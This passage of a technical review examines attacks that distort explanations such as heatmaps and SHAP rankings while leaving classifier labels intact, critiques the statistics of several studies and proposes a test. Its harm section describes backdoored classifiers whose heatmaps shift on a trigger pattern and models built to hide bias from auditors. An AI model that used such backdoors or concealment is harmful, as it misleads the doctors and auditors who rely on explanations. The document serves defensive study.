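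Across the four findings shared by the prototype and the researchers' models, the average AUC fell by 8.6%, and the SSIM between the original and new heatmaps stayed above 0.88. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps could be irrelevant to the model's output.

That conclusion needs more support. An 8.6% fall is far smaller than the one in the main experiment, so the attack probably left the prototype's answer unchanged on many X-rays. A good heatmap should also stay the same on those X-rays, which would raise the average SSIM. Zhang and colleagues do show four X-rays on which the predicted probability changed a lot and the heatmap changed little. Averaging SSIM over only the X-rays whose labels flipped would have been a better test.

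The prototype test also covered only attacks that flip the label. Zhang and colleagues write that the prototype's heatmaps may not be robust either, but they report no attempt to change them while keeping the label the same.

### Could radiologists see the changes?

Two radiologists, both co-authors of the study, read 270 pairs of X-rays, 120 from the label-flipping experiment and 150 from the heatmap experiment. Each pair had an original and an altered version in random order, and the radiologists had to pick the altered one. Both had practised on another 150 pairs with the answers marked.

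The reader with 15 years of experience in chest imaging picked correctly in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the reader with two years of experience did so in 63 (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues take these scores as evidence that even experts struggle to spot the changes and suggest that clinical experience helps.

Someone who flipped a coin for each pair would get about 135 right. The experienced reader's 121 is a little below that, and a guesser would score that low about one time in 20. The other reader's 63 is nearly nine standard deviations below chance. If both readers had to choose an image every time, the less experienced one must have seen a difference but consistently picked the wrong image, getting 207 pairs wrong.

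A likelier explanation is that the readers were allowed to answer "cannot tell". Then a score of 63 might include 63 correct answers, a similar number of wrong ones and many abstentions. The main text doesn't mention this option or say how many answers were wrong, so the scores can't show how visible the changes were. They also can't support the point about experience, because neither reader did better than chance.

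The article doesn't split the scores by type of attack either, so it doesn't show whether one kind of alteration is easier to see. The test was easier than clinical practice in one respect, because the readers knew that one image in every pair had been altered and could compare it with the original. A radiologist at work sees one image and has no reason to suspect that it has been altered.

### One attack, both outcomes

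A label-flipping attack can also move a heatmap by accident. Researchers trained a ResNet-50 network to separate benign from malignant lesions in breast ultrasound images, with a reported accuracy of 99.09%. They then altered the images with 25 steps of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The FGSM formula does not include the heatmap, and each step changes every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the classification loss.

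For one malignant image, the network kept its label with very high confidence, but the bright area of the Grad-CAM map moved from the centre to the bottom left. For another, the network went from 100% confidence in "malignant" to high confidence in "benign". No pixel in either image changed by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

So an attacker who tries to flip a label and fails may still mislead a doctor about where the tumour is. But the evidence is one image for each outcome, with no figures for how often each happened or how far heatmaps moved on average, so it shows only that both outcomes are possible.

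### Which explanations move most?

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested explanation-only attacks on a much wider range of models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They say earlier medical research had overlooked such attacks, but they don't cite the radiology study, which had already tried them on chest X-rays. They used three public datasets: photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, and retinal scans. Four of their eight classifiers were convolutional networks and four were transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other.

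Their attack is a version of Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack. It minimises

(1/k) Σ I(x′)ᵢ + λ · loss(x′)

where the sum runs over the k pixels that originally ranked highest, I(x′)ᵢ is the importance of pixel i after the attack, and the loss is the classification loss for the original label. The program saves an altered image only if its label hasn't changed. The researchers attacked 100 randomly chosen test images for each explanation method, with a limit of two grey levels per pixel and 100 steps.

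Besides SSIM, they used their own measure, convolution density agreement. It averages each heatmap over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, divides by the total so that the importance scores add up to 1, and subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps from 1. Because of the averaging, a bright spot can move to the next pixel without lowering the agreement much. For both measures, 1 means that the explanation didn't change.

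The table gives the lowest and highest averages for each method. Each range covers four networks and three datasets.

| Explanation method | SSIM | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Convolutional networks* | | |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62–0.93 | 0.60–0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38–0.86 | 0.56–0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28–0.76 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Gradient × input | 0.23–0.66 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Gradient map | 0.27–0.45 | 0.44–0.76 |
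| Grad-CAM | 0.33–0.65 | 0.35–0.64 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.23–0.54 | 0.54–0.77 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.26–0.79 | 0.34–0.60 |
| *Transformers* | | |
| AttnLRP | 0.53–1.00 | 0.64–0.96 |
| LibraGrad | 0.27–0.59 | 0.29–0.84 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Repetto and colleagues call it the most robust method for convolutional networks on every measure. Their figures support this for SSIM, where it came first or tied for first in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. On the agreement measure, it came first in only six.

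How vulnerable the ordinary gradient map appears depends on the measure. On the pneumonia X-rays with ResNet-50, its SSIM was 0.31, but its agreement was 0.76, slightly better than SmoothGrad's. Many individual pixels had changed importance, but the important ones were still in much the same parts of the image, so a radiologist would probably have seen the same region highlighted. Repetto and colleagues conclude that gradient maps are among the most vulnerable methods, but this is true only when the maps are compared pixel by pixel.

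The results also depended on the type of image. Integrated gradients had an SSIM of 0.68 to 0.76 on the retinal scans but 0.28 to 0.47 on the other two datasets. Explanations from AttnLRP, a method designed for transformers, barely changed on the retinal scans, with an SSIM of at least 0.96 on all four networks. This is an exception to the researchers' general conclusion that current explanations are highly sensitive to very small perturbations.

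The ranking also depends on the attack. In the radiology study, SmoothGrad had an SSIM of 0.51 after an explanation-only attack, hardly better than the gradient map's 0.46 and 0.47. That attack pulled the heatmap towards a square, while Repetto and colleagues' attack only pushed importance away from the top-ranked pixels and was limited to two grey levels. When Repetto and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 16 grey levels, explanations moved further from the originals, although SmoothGrad remained fairly stable.

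Some of the apparent robustness may also come from weaknesses in the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues had to smooth ReLU networks before they could follow the gradients of a heatmap, but the algorithm Repetto and colleagues describe has no such step. The figures from Repetto and colleagues show only how much damage this attack did, and a stronger one might do more.

The study had no label-flipping experiment for comparison. The classifiers were right on 87% to 97% of the attacked images, so the unchanged label was usually correct, but the results don't separate out the images where it was wrong.

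### Attacks compared with ordinary noise

Repetto and colleagues also lowered the contrast of their images, compressed them as JPEGs, or added speckle noise like that from an imperfect sensor, because a heatmap that changes whenever an image is compressed would be a problem even in a hospital without attackers. The table gives the SSIM between the original and new explanations for skin lesions with ResNet-50, and the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. Accuracy on the unaltered test set was 0.91.

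| | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

For the three methods based on Grad-CAM, the attack did far more damage than lower contrast, and clearly more than JPEG compression or speckle. For SmoothGrad, the attack did no more damage than any of these. So a method can look robust to attacks partly because it is equally unstable when image quality drops. If a hospital expects poor scans more often than attacks, Grad-CAM++ may suit it better than SmoothGrad, at least by this measure.

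The comparison is inexact because the attack could change each pixel by only two grey levels, while the ordinary corruptions had no such limit. JPEG compression and speckle also changed many of the classifier's labels. The new heatmaps may therefore explain different diagnoses, so some of the difference under those two corruptions could be appropriate. Lower contrast gives the cleanest comparison because it reduced accuracy by only one percentage point.

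Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo also compared their ImageNet attack with noise. Their method, eXIAA, first finds the model's second choice of label. If the model labels a photograph "dog" and its second choice is "cat", eXIAA finds the picture that the model labels "cat" with the most confidence. It then gets the explanation of the cat picture, takes the most important fraction k of its values, and blends them faintly into the dog picture, with a weight α setting the strength of the blend.

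They measured the change in an explanation by adding up the absolute differences and dividing by the total of the original. On this scale, two maps of equal total importance with no overlap would differ by 200%. With α = 0.06 and k = 10%, the results for a SHAP variant based on DeepLIFT were:

| | Change in explanation, eXIAA | Change in explanation, random noise | Change in confidence, eXIAA | Change in confidence, random noise |
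|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33% | 0.93% |
| ViT-B16 (a transformer) | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 0.46% |

On the transformer, the deliberate attack did nearly twice as much damage as random noise, but it had little advantage over noise on ResNet-18. When the program injected only 1% or 5% of the values, noise changed ResNet-18's explanations slightly more than the attack did at every strength, and it left the pictures more similar to the originals. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms noise of the same strength, but their own figures don't support that claim for ResNet-18 at these percentages.

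The average reported change in confidence was usually below 5% and rose above 10% only for the stronger blends. Some individual labels may have flipped even where the average change was small. The photographs most likely to flip are those where the model's confidence in the top two labels was already close, because the method adds features of the runner-up label.

### Attacks that need fewer details of the model

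An attacker without access to gradients can search by trial and error. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduced an evolutionary attack that does this. It generates many altered versions of an image and scores each one by how closely its explanation matches a target and how little the model's output probabilities have changed. Each new round starts from the best versions, so the explanation gradually moves towards the target while the prediction stays roughly constant.

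Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, argue that black-box attacks on explanations need too many queries to the model when they adjust individual pixels. Coarse explanations, such as those from Grad-CAM and LIME, are also hard to change this way. Their attack instead adds semi-transparent coloured circles to the image, using an evolutionary algorithm to select them.

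Using circles is more efficient partly because the attacker has fewer numbers to adjust. Each circle needs roughly seven, for its position, radius, colour and transparency, so 100 circles need about 700, compared with about 150,000 pixel values in a typical input. A circle also covers a whole patch of the image, which suits explanations that work at that scale.

Williams and colleagues tested this on medical and everyday images and report that it outperforms the best earlier methods. If the result holds up, an outsider who can query a hospital's model repeatedly could attack the coarse heatmaps that clinicians are likely to see. But the circles might be easier to notice than a change of two grey levels, especially if they tint a grey X-ray.

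### Vision-language models and a much larger budget

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour compared an explanation-only attack with ordinary label-flipping attacks, which the chest X-ray study hadn't done. They used everyday photographs and CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. CLIP measures how well an image and a text match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their two lists point in the same direction. It labels a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each possible label and picking the best match. A heatmap comes from comparing each patch of the photograph with the text.

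The X-Shift attack makes some patches of a photograph match an unrelated word, while the photograph as a whole keeps its label. In one example, CLIP still labels a picture "bench", but the heatmap for that label moves off the bench. The attacker doesn't change the model but needs its gradients, which anyone can compute for CLIP because its weights are public.

Babadi and Karimipour measured how much the attack changed the heatmaps by comparing the top-ranked patches before and after it. They divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either, so a lower overlap means a larger change. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet, depending on the version of CLIP, and between 0.73 and 0.87 on another collection, Flickr30k. At 0.87, about 93% of the top patches were still on top, so the attack barely moved some of the heatmaps.

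They then ran FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) on the same photographs. PGD repeats the FGSM step many times while keeping every pixel within the budget. The comparison used two photographs, an airplane for the larger version of CLIP and a cat for the smaller.

| | X-Shift | FGSM and PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 4/255 | 128/255 |
| Label | kept | flipped |
| Overlap of top patches, airplane | 0.23 | 0.15–0.20 |
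| Overlap of top patches, cat | 0.50 | 0.06–0.38 |
| Cosine similarity of the whole image before and after | 0.87 and 0.95 | 0.12–0.49 |
| Largest change in any label's probability | 0.0003 | 0.0014–0.0061 |

The label-flipping attacks moved the heatmaps further than X-Shift did in every case, so an attack that flips the label can also disturb the explanation. Babadi and Karimipour conclude that standard attacks can't reproduce what X-Shift does, even with a much larger budget, which is correct if the label has to stay the same.

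It is hard to conclude more than that because the attacks had different perturbation limits. A limit of 128/255 is 32 times X-Shift's 4/255 and lets a pixel move halfway from black to white, which would visibly damage most photographs. The larger change in the heatmaps may come from the size of the perturbation and not from the attack's aim. Running all the attacks at 4/255 on a few hundred photographs would have separated these two effects.

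Babadi and Karimipour's test of X-Shift's components raises another doubt. The overlap was 0.82 when they used only the term designed to move the explanation, and 0.79 with the full attack. It was lowest, at 0.72, when they removed that term and kept two others. They describe this last version as barely altering the heatmap, but by their own definition it altered the heatmap most. This may be because one of the remaining terms also pushes patches towards the unrelated word.

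The probability figures are the weakest part of the comparison. Even the attacks that flipped the label hardly changed any probability, so the small changes under X-Shift are little evidence that it preserves the model's confidence. If no probability moved by more than 0.0061, the top label's probability can't have been more than about 0.012 above the next highest before a flip.

The likely reason is that the researchers left out the temperature, a small number that CLIP's training formula divides each similarity by before turning the similarities into probabilities. If two labels have similarities of 0.25 and 0.20, their probabilities are 51% and 49% without a temperature, but 99% and 1% with a temperature of 0.01. The formula that X-Shift uses to preserve the label has no temperature, and the definition of the probability change doesn't specify one. The reported values make sense only without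 one.

X-Shift kept the label in both photographs, but a user who saw a percentage beside it might still have noticed that the percentage changed. If the probabilities covered 80 labels, each would be close to 1.25%, and a change of 0.0003 in one label's probability would mean that its similarity had shifted by about 0.024 relative to the rest. With a temperature of 0.01, the same shift would change that label's odds by a factor of about 11.

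## Are explanations easier to distort on correctly classified inputs?

None of the experiments described so far compared explanation distortion on images the model got right with distortion on images it got wrong, and no other published study seems to have done so. Nobody has therefore established that explanations are easier to distort on correctly classified inputs. This claim could mean one of three things, and the evidence differs for each.

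| Claim | Comparison it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs are easier targets. | The same attack on images the model labels correctly and images it labels incorrectly | No direct test |
| Explanations move further when the label survives. | Perturbations of the same size that keep the label and that flip it | Weak, and mostly against the claim |
| Explanations change before labels do. | The smallest change that distorts the explanation and the smallest that flips the label, on the same input | Fairly good, with exceptions |

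### Explanations often change before labels do

The size of change needed to flip a label depends on the margin and on how fast the margin can shrink. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Hein and Andriushchenko that relates a label's robustness to the ratio

(f_c − f_j) / ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖

where f_c is the score of the predicted label and f_j is the score of a rival. The top line is the margin, and the bottom line is the fastest rate at which a small change to the input can reduce it. Chen and colleagues write down a similar ratio for explanations, (I_i − I_j) / ‖∇I_i − ∇I_j‖, where I_i and I_j are the importance scores of two features. It estimates how much the input has to change before feature j overtakes feature i.

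Suppose an image has a margin of 2, which can shrink by at most 10 per unit of change to the image. Flipping the label then takes a change of at least 0.2. If the explanation's top pixel leads the next by 0.5, and that lead can shrink by 50 per unit, a change of 0.01 is enough to swap the two pixels, a twentieth of what the label flip needs. But if the margin is only 0.1, a change of 0.01 can also flip the label, so which output changes first depends on the image.

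In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the chest X-ray study, counted changes to both explanations and labels in text classifiers. They took 200 texts from each of three collections of news stories and film reviews and made small edits, such as typos, missing words, reordered words and synonyms. They scored each word by how much the model's confidence in its label fell when they removed that word, then checked whether the edit changed the top-scoring word. They tested six models with 18 combinations of edit and strength, for a total of 64,800 cases.

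| Model | Label changed | Top word changed, all cases | Top word changed, label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 3.9% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 8B | 3.7% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.2% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 70B | 1.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

For every model, the explanation's top word changed far more often than the label. Similarly, Ghorbani and colleagues found that adding random noise to photographs displaced most of the top 1,000 pixels without changing the label.

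The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the winning label has to stay ahead of one to three rivals, while the top word has to stay ahead of every other word in the text. Some edits also deleted words, and a deleted word can't remain the top word. When the edits preserved the meaning, as with synonyms or translation into German and back, the top word changed in only 2% to 3% of cases. Repetto and colleagues also found that one explanation method, AttnLRP, gave explanations of retinal scans that barely changed even under attack. Explanations often change before labels do, but this depends on the explanation method, the kind of perturbation and how large a shift counts as a change.

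### When the label flips, the explanation usually moves more

The last two columns of the table are nearly the same for BERT and RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unstable explanations aren't just a side effect of changed labels. That is right for these two models. But the labels almost never changed, so the two columns describe almost the same cases and provide little evidence about whether explanations change more when the label stays the same.

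The results for the other four models are more informative. When the researchers left out the cases with a changed label, the rate at which the top word changed fell by about 10% to 15%. They left out very few cases, so the top word must have changed much more often in those cases than in the rest. For Qwen 7B, the top word changed in 12.5% of the 96.1% of cases where the label stayed the same. The overall rate was 14.7%, so the top word must have changed in about 69% of the remaining cases. The same calculation gives between 54% and 61% for the other three models. By these estimates, which rely on rounded figures, the top word was roughly four to eight times as likely to change when the label flipped.

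This is the opposite of the claim, but it doesn't prove that flipping the label causes the explanation to change, because a harsher edit is more likely to change both the label and the explanation. The comparison between X-Shift and ordinary label-flipping attacks had the same problem, because the label-flipping attacks also had a much larger perturbation budget.

Part of the change in the explanation may also be appropriate, since a new label needs a new explanation. A fair test would track the explanation for the original label as well as the one displayed.

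Requiring the label to stay correct only restricts the attacker, so the largest possible distortion of the explanation within a given budget is at least as large when the attacker may flip the label.

### The margin argument

The best argument that explanations are easier to distort on correctly classified inputs is that models tend to be more confident when they are right. Correctly classified images therefore tend to be further from the point at which the label flips, so an attacker who wants to change only the explanation is less likely to flip the label by accident.

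Suppose two images have margins that can shrink by at most 10 per unit of change, and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.05. The correctly classified image has a margin of 2, so the boundary where its label would flip is 0.2 away. The attacker can't reach that boundary, so the requirement to keep the label unchanged doesn't rule out any perturbation within the budget. The misclassified image has a margin of 0.1, so its boundary is 0.01 away. The attacker has to avoid moving this image more than 0.01 towards the boundary, but can still use the whole budget in other directions.

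How much the label condition restricts the attacker depends on the number of input values. If the image had only two pixels and ε limited the total length of the perturbation, the allowed changes would fill a disc, and the boundary would cut off about 37% of it. A colour photograph has about 150,000 input values, and in that many dimensions almost all random perturbations of length 0.05 are nearly parallel to the boundary. Practically none would cross it, even if it were only 0.01 away. The label condition therefore matters only if the directions that distort the heatmap also lower the margin. Dombrowski and colleagues' attacks changed the heatmap while keeping the score almost constant, which suggests that attackers can often distort the heatmap without lowering the margin.

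*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the premise about margins. It uses a different kind of explanation, a set of pixels that guarantees the label. If those pixels stay fixed, changing each of the others by up to ε can't alter the prediction. A program called a verifier proves this mathematically, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how hard someone searched for a counterexample.

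Wu and colleagues trained two small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, one in the usual way and one on attacked images (adversarial training). For each network, they sampled 300 correctly classified digits and 300 misclassified ones, and they set ε to 5% of the pixel range.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary network* | | |
| Digits whose label no change within ε can flip | 4% | 0.3% |
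| Average explanation size, in pixels | 177 | 399 |
| *Adversarially trained network* | | |
| Digits whose label no change within ε can flip | 52.3% | 2% |
| Average explanation size, in pixels | 128 | 311 |

The correct predictions were harder to flip, as the margin argument assumes. The explanation sizes also suggest this. On the ordinary network, an attacker could alter about 607 of the 784 pixels in an average correctly classified MNIST digit, each by up to 5%, with no risk of flipping the label, compared with about 385 in an incorrectly classified one. These averages exclude digits whose label couldn't flip even if every pixel changed by that much.

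A smaller explanation isn't necessarily a more stable one. After a small change to the image, a set of 177 pixels could be replaced by 177 others, and Wu and colleagues didn't test for this. Their method finds a set from which no pixel can be dropped, which isn't necessarily the smallest set. If the program checks the pixels in another order, it may find a different set for the same unaltered image.

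The margin argument also accounts only for the label, which it implies restricts the attacker less often on correct inputs. It doesn't account for how easily the explanation itself moves, which depends on how sharply the model's score curves near the image. If the score curves more sharply close to the boundary, where misclassified images often lie, explanations for those images could move further even though the attacker has less freedom.

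### Are explanations steadier when the model is confident?

Correct predictions tend to be confident, so research on confidence gives a hint about correct predictions. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP explanations vary without an attacker. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by replacing other features with values from a random sample of the data, so a new sample can change the explanation. The researchers drew five samples of 100 rows each and compared the explanations they produced for the same prediction by the same model.

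A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. The model gave one credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the three main reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history. This applicant was unusual. For a typical applicant in the same dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

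Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability of at least 90% or at most 10%, with uncertain ones, with a probability between 40% and 60%. The explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more. If confidence is a good proxy for correctness, this counts against the claim that correctly classified inputs are easier targets, because their explanations would usually vary less.

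The exception was Give Me Some Credit, a dataset in which only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. For several types of model, explanations of confident predictions on this dataset varied more than explanations of uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the importance scores may have been so small and close together that minor fluctuations reordered them.

SHAP's arithmetic makes this plausible. The scores for one prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. If the average predicted risk is 7% and one borrower's is 2%, the scores for all ten features must add up to −0.05. When the total is this small, the gaps between features' scores can easily be tiny. A diagnostic model for a rare disease might behave the same way, since most of its correct predictions would be high-confidence predictions that the patient is healthy.

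These results are indirect. Hwang and colleagues kept the input fixed and varied the random sample, while an attacker changes the input. They also sorted predictions by confidence, which is only a rough guide to whether a prediction is correct. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use a network's confidence and the size of its verified explanation to predict whether the network was right. The classifier was correct 82% of the time for handwritten digits and 73% for traffic signs, on samples where random guessing would score 50%.

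### Why existing results are hard to compare

Many researchers, including Ghorbani and colleagues, test only images that the model classified correctly, so they have no misclassified images for comparison. Repetto and colleagues included misclassified inputs but didn't report them separately.

The same selection happens in medical research without attacks. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion. They showed saliency maps only for lesions the networks classified correctly. Some of those maps highlighted hairs or dark regions, so a correct label did not guarantee a sensible map. Readers can't tell whether the maps for misdiagnosed lesions were worse.

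A study that did include both groups could still mislead, because classifiers tend to be right more often when they are confident. For example, a classifier might be confident about 800 of 1,000 X-rays and get 760 of those right, but be uncertain about the other 200 and get 120 right. If an attack displaced 40% of the top pixels on every confident image and 60% on every uncertain one, whether or not the label was correct, the average would be about 43% for correctly classified images and 53% for misclassified ones. Correct classification would appear to reduce the distortion by about 10 percentage points, although confidence accounted for the whole difference.

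The way researchers measure distortion can also create a difference. Chen and colleagues define a saliency map as the gradient of the label's probability, p. Other researchers use the gradient of the score, s, from which the model calculates the probability. For a model with two classes, the two maps are related by

∇p = p(1 − p)∇s

when s is the gap between the two classes' scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the probability is 50% but only 0.0099 when it is 99%. Suppose an attack changes the score gradient for two pixels from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and leaves the probability alone. The distance between the probability maps is 0.71 at 50% confidence and 0.028 at 99%, so the confident prediction's explanation looks 25 times as stable. In both cases, though, the two pixels have swapped places, and a heatmap scaled to its own brightest point would look exactly the same at either confidence.

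The factor can also exaggerate distortion. If an attack lowers the probability from 99% to 91% and leaves the score gradient unchanged, every value in the probability map grows about eightfold. The distance between the maps is then large, even though a user would see the same heatmap. Dividing each map by its total, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, solves both problems.

Rankings avoid this scaling problem, but they can make trivial changes look important when several features have nearly equal scores. For one model on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons between runs. Yet none of the distances exceeded the level they had calculated for randomly allocated importance. A researcher could call the same explanations stable or unstable, depending on the measure.

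### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would attack correct and incorrect predictions in the same way, first as they come and then in matched pairs:

1. Choose a dataset with reliable diagnoses and a classifier that hasn't seen the test images. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, about 3,000 images will supply 300 errors.
2. Run the same explanation-only attack on every image at several values of ε, with the predicted label held fixed even when it is wrong. Add random noise of the same size as a baseline.
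3. Scale each map by its total, then record how far the bright area moves, how many of the top pixels stay on top, and how much the label's probability changes.
4. Pair each misclassified image with a correctly classified one that has the same predicted label and nearly the same margin and distance to the boundary. Compare the distortion within each pair.

The comparison before matching is the one that matters to a hospital, because it shows whether patients with correct diagnoses are more likely to get distorted heatmaps. The matched comparison helps explain any difference. If the margin argument is right, heatmaps for correctly classified images should be easier to distort before matching, and most of the difference should disappear afterwards. If a difference remains, something besides the margin must contribute to it, such as the curvature of the score.

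The researchers could use the same images to test the other two claims. To see whether explanations change more when the label stays the same, they would repeat the attack without requiring it to preserve the label, then compare how much the explanations changed under equal-sized perturbations that did and didn't flip the label. For each image, they would also record the smallest ε that flips the label and the smallest that changes the explanation by more than a threshold chosen in advance.

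Comparing correctly and incorrectly classified inputs requires a strong attack, because a weak one could make both groups look equally safe. On a dataset of brain networks, Chen and colleagues found that 81% of the top 50 features stayed in the top 50 when the attack maximised the distance between explanations, but only 46% did when it targeted the ranking directly.

Unreliable diagnoses would be an even bigger problem. Suppose a classifier for a single disease is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, but 10% of the reference labels are wrong at random. Then 90 of the 900 correct predictions would appear to be errors, and 10 of the 100 real errors would appear to be correct. Half of the 180 apparent errors would be correct predictions, and any real difference between the groups would shrink by about half. The physicians who checked CheXpert's labels found an error rate above 10%, so a dataset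 with biopsy results or a consensus of several experts would be a much better choice.

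## If the diagnosis is still right, what harm can a wrong explanation do?

A doctor may use a heatmap to decide whether to believe a diagnosis or where to take a tissue sample. A hospital may use heatmaps to judge whether the software reaches its diagnoses for the right reasons. An explanation-only attack can cause harm by misleading either of them, even if the diagnosis is correct.

### Four routes to harm

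Researchers have demonstrated the technical side of most of these routes, but the harm to patients is largely a matter of argument.

| What goes wrong | Clinical case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor rejects correct advice. | The software correctly reports a pleural effusion, but the heatmap covers the shoulder. The doctor assumes the software is broken and leaves the fluid untreated. | Argued |
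| The doctor acts on the wrong location. | The label "malignant" is correct, but the highlight is next to the tumour. The biopsy needle takes healthy tissue, and the result comes back negative. | Shifted heatmaps observed in experiments; the misplaced biopsy argued |
| A biased model passes an audit. | A pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, but its heatmaps cover the lung, so the auditor approves it. | Observed with criminal-justice data; argued for medicine |
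| Monitoring misses the fault. | A hospital checks the software's accuracy every month and finds no change, while the heatmaps have been wrong since the last update. | Unchanged accuracy observed in experiments; the missed fault in a hospital argued |

Whether a doctor rejects correct advice probably depends on how well she can read the image herself. If the effusion is obvious, she has little reason to care about a bright patch over the shoulder on the heatmap. If the X-ray is hard to read, the heatmap may be her only way to check the label, and a strange one could lead her to reject a correct diagnosis. Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, argues that an attacker can cause wrong decisions by changing the explanation without affecting the prediction. Imam's experiment involved models and patient records but no doctors, so it can't show how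 often this would happen.

A doctor will act on a false location only if she trusts the heatmap. Fang and Choromanska (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, describe how an attacker could build that trust. They retrained a chest X-ray classifier so that its heatmaps stayed correct on ordinary images. When an image contained a moiré pattern, the stripes that often appear in a photograph of a screen, the heatmap moved to the image's border or another irrelevant region, while classification remained accurate. A radiologist is unlikely to look for pneumonia at the border of an X-ray, so moving the heatmap to a neighbouring patch of lung would be more dangerous. She can also check the heatmap against the scan, so the risk is probably highest when the lesion is faint or the scan shows several suspicious areas.

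In an audit, the attacker wants the explanation to look sensible. A faithful heatmap would show that the pneumothorax classifier relies on the chest drain, so the developer makes the heatmaps highlight the collapsed lung instead. The harm comes later, when the classifier misses a pneumothorax in a patient who doesn't have a drain yet. This kind of concealment can work. Slack and colleagues built a model that judged defendants by race, yet LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first.

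Fang and Choromanska produced the reverse effect in a model that predicts credit card defaults. On ordinary records, credit balance and payment history ranked as the strongest indicators. Setting education and marital status to "unknown" triggered the attack, and sex then ranked first. An attacker might use the same method to make a sound clinical model look biased.

An unnoticed fault in the heatmaps gives the other kinds of harm more time to occur, though it isn't a harm in itself. Fang and Choromanska designed their attack to pass the tests a hospital would normally run on a model it had downloaded. They also tried four existing backdoor defences, and none worked.

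Imam used records of 5,110 patients to predict strokes, changed some training labels so that the data listed two-year-olds as stroke patients, then retrained three models. The accuracy of the best one, a random forest, barely changed, but in its SHAP explanation, gender replaced body mass index as the second most important feature. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this change. However, the false labels may have changed what the model relied on, in which case the new ranking accurately explained a slightly damaged model.

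### Can a doctor catch a flipped label?

A flipped label does more direct harm than a distorted heatmap. If a doctor accepts "no finding" for a patient with cancer, the patient goes untreated whatever the heatmap shows. But a small perturbation leaves the visible signs of disease in place, so a doctor who examines the image may realise the label is wrong. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about attacks that add imperceptible noise. A distorted heatmap is harder to check against the image than a wrong label.

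Zhou and colleagues tested a case that is harder for the reader, in which the attack also changes the visible signs. They trained generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. Of the 363 test images that their classifier had diagnosed correctly, it misdiagnosed 251 (69.1%) after they were altered. The attack succeeded more often when it removed signs of cancer than when it added them. It hid 42 of the 44 cancers that the classifier had detected and produced a false cancer diagnosis in 209 of the 319 negative images.

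Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and marked each one as real, not real or unsure.

| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 61% |

The detection rates in the middle column are misleading without the false-alarm rates in the right column. The least experienced reader recognised 44% of the altered images but also mistook 39% of the real ones for altered, so she could barely tell them apart. The reader with 12 years of experience recognised fewer altered images but never mistook a real one for altered.

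The researchers next trained the readers on 100 pairs of real and altered images and tested them on a new set. The reader with 13 years of experience now recognised 65% of the altered images, but her score on real images fell to 49%, so she had mostly become more suspicious. The reader with 12 years of experience did benefit, recognising 51% of the altered images while still getting 97% of the real ones right.

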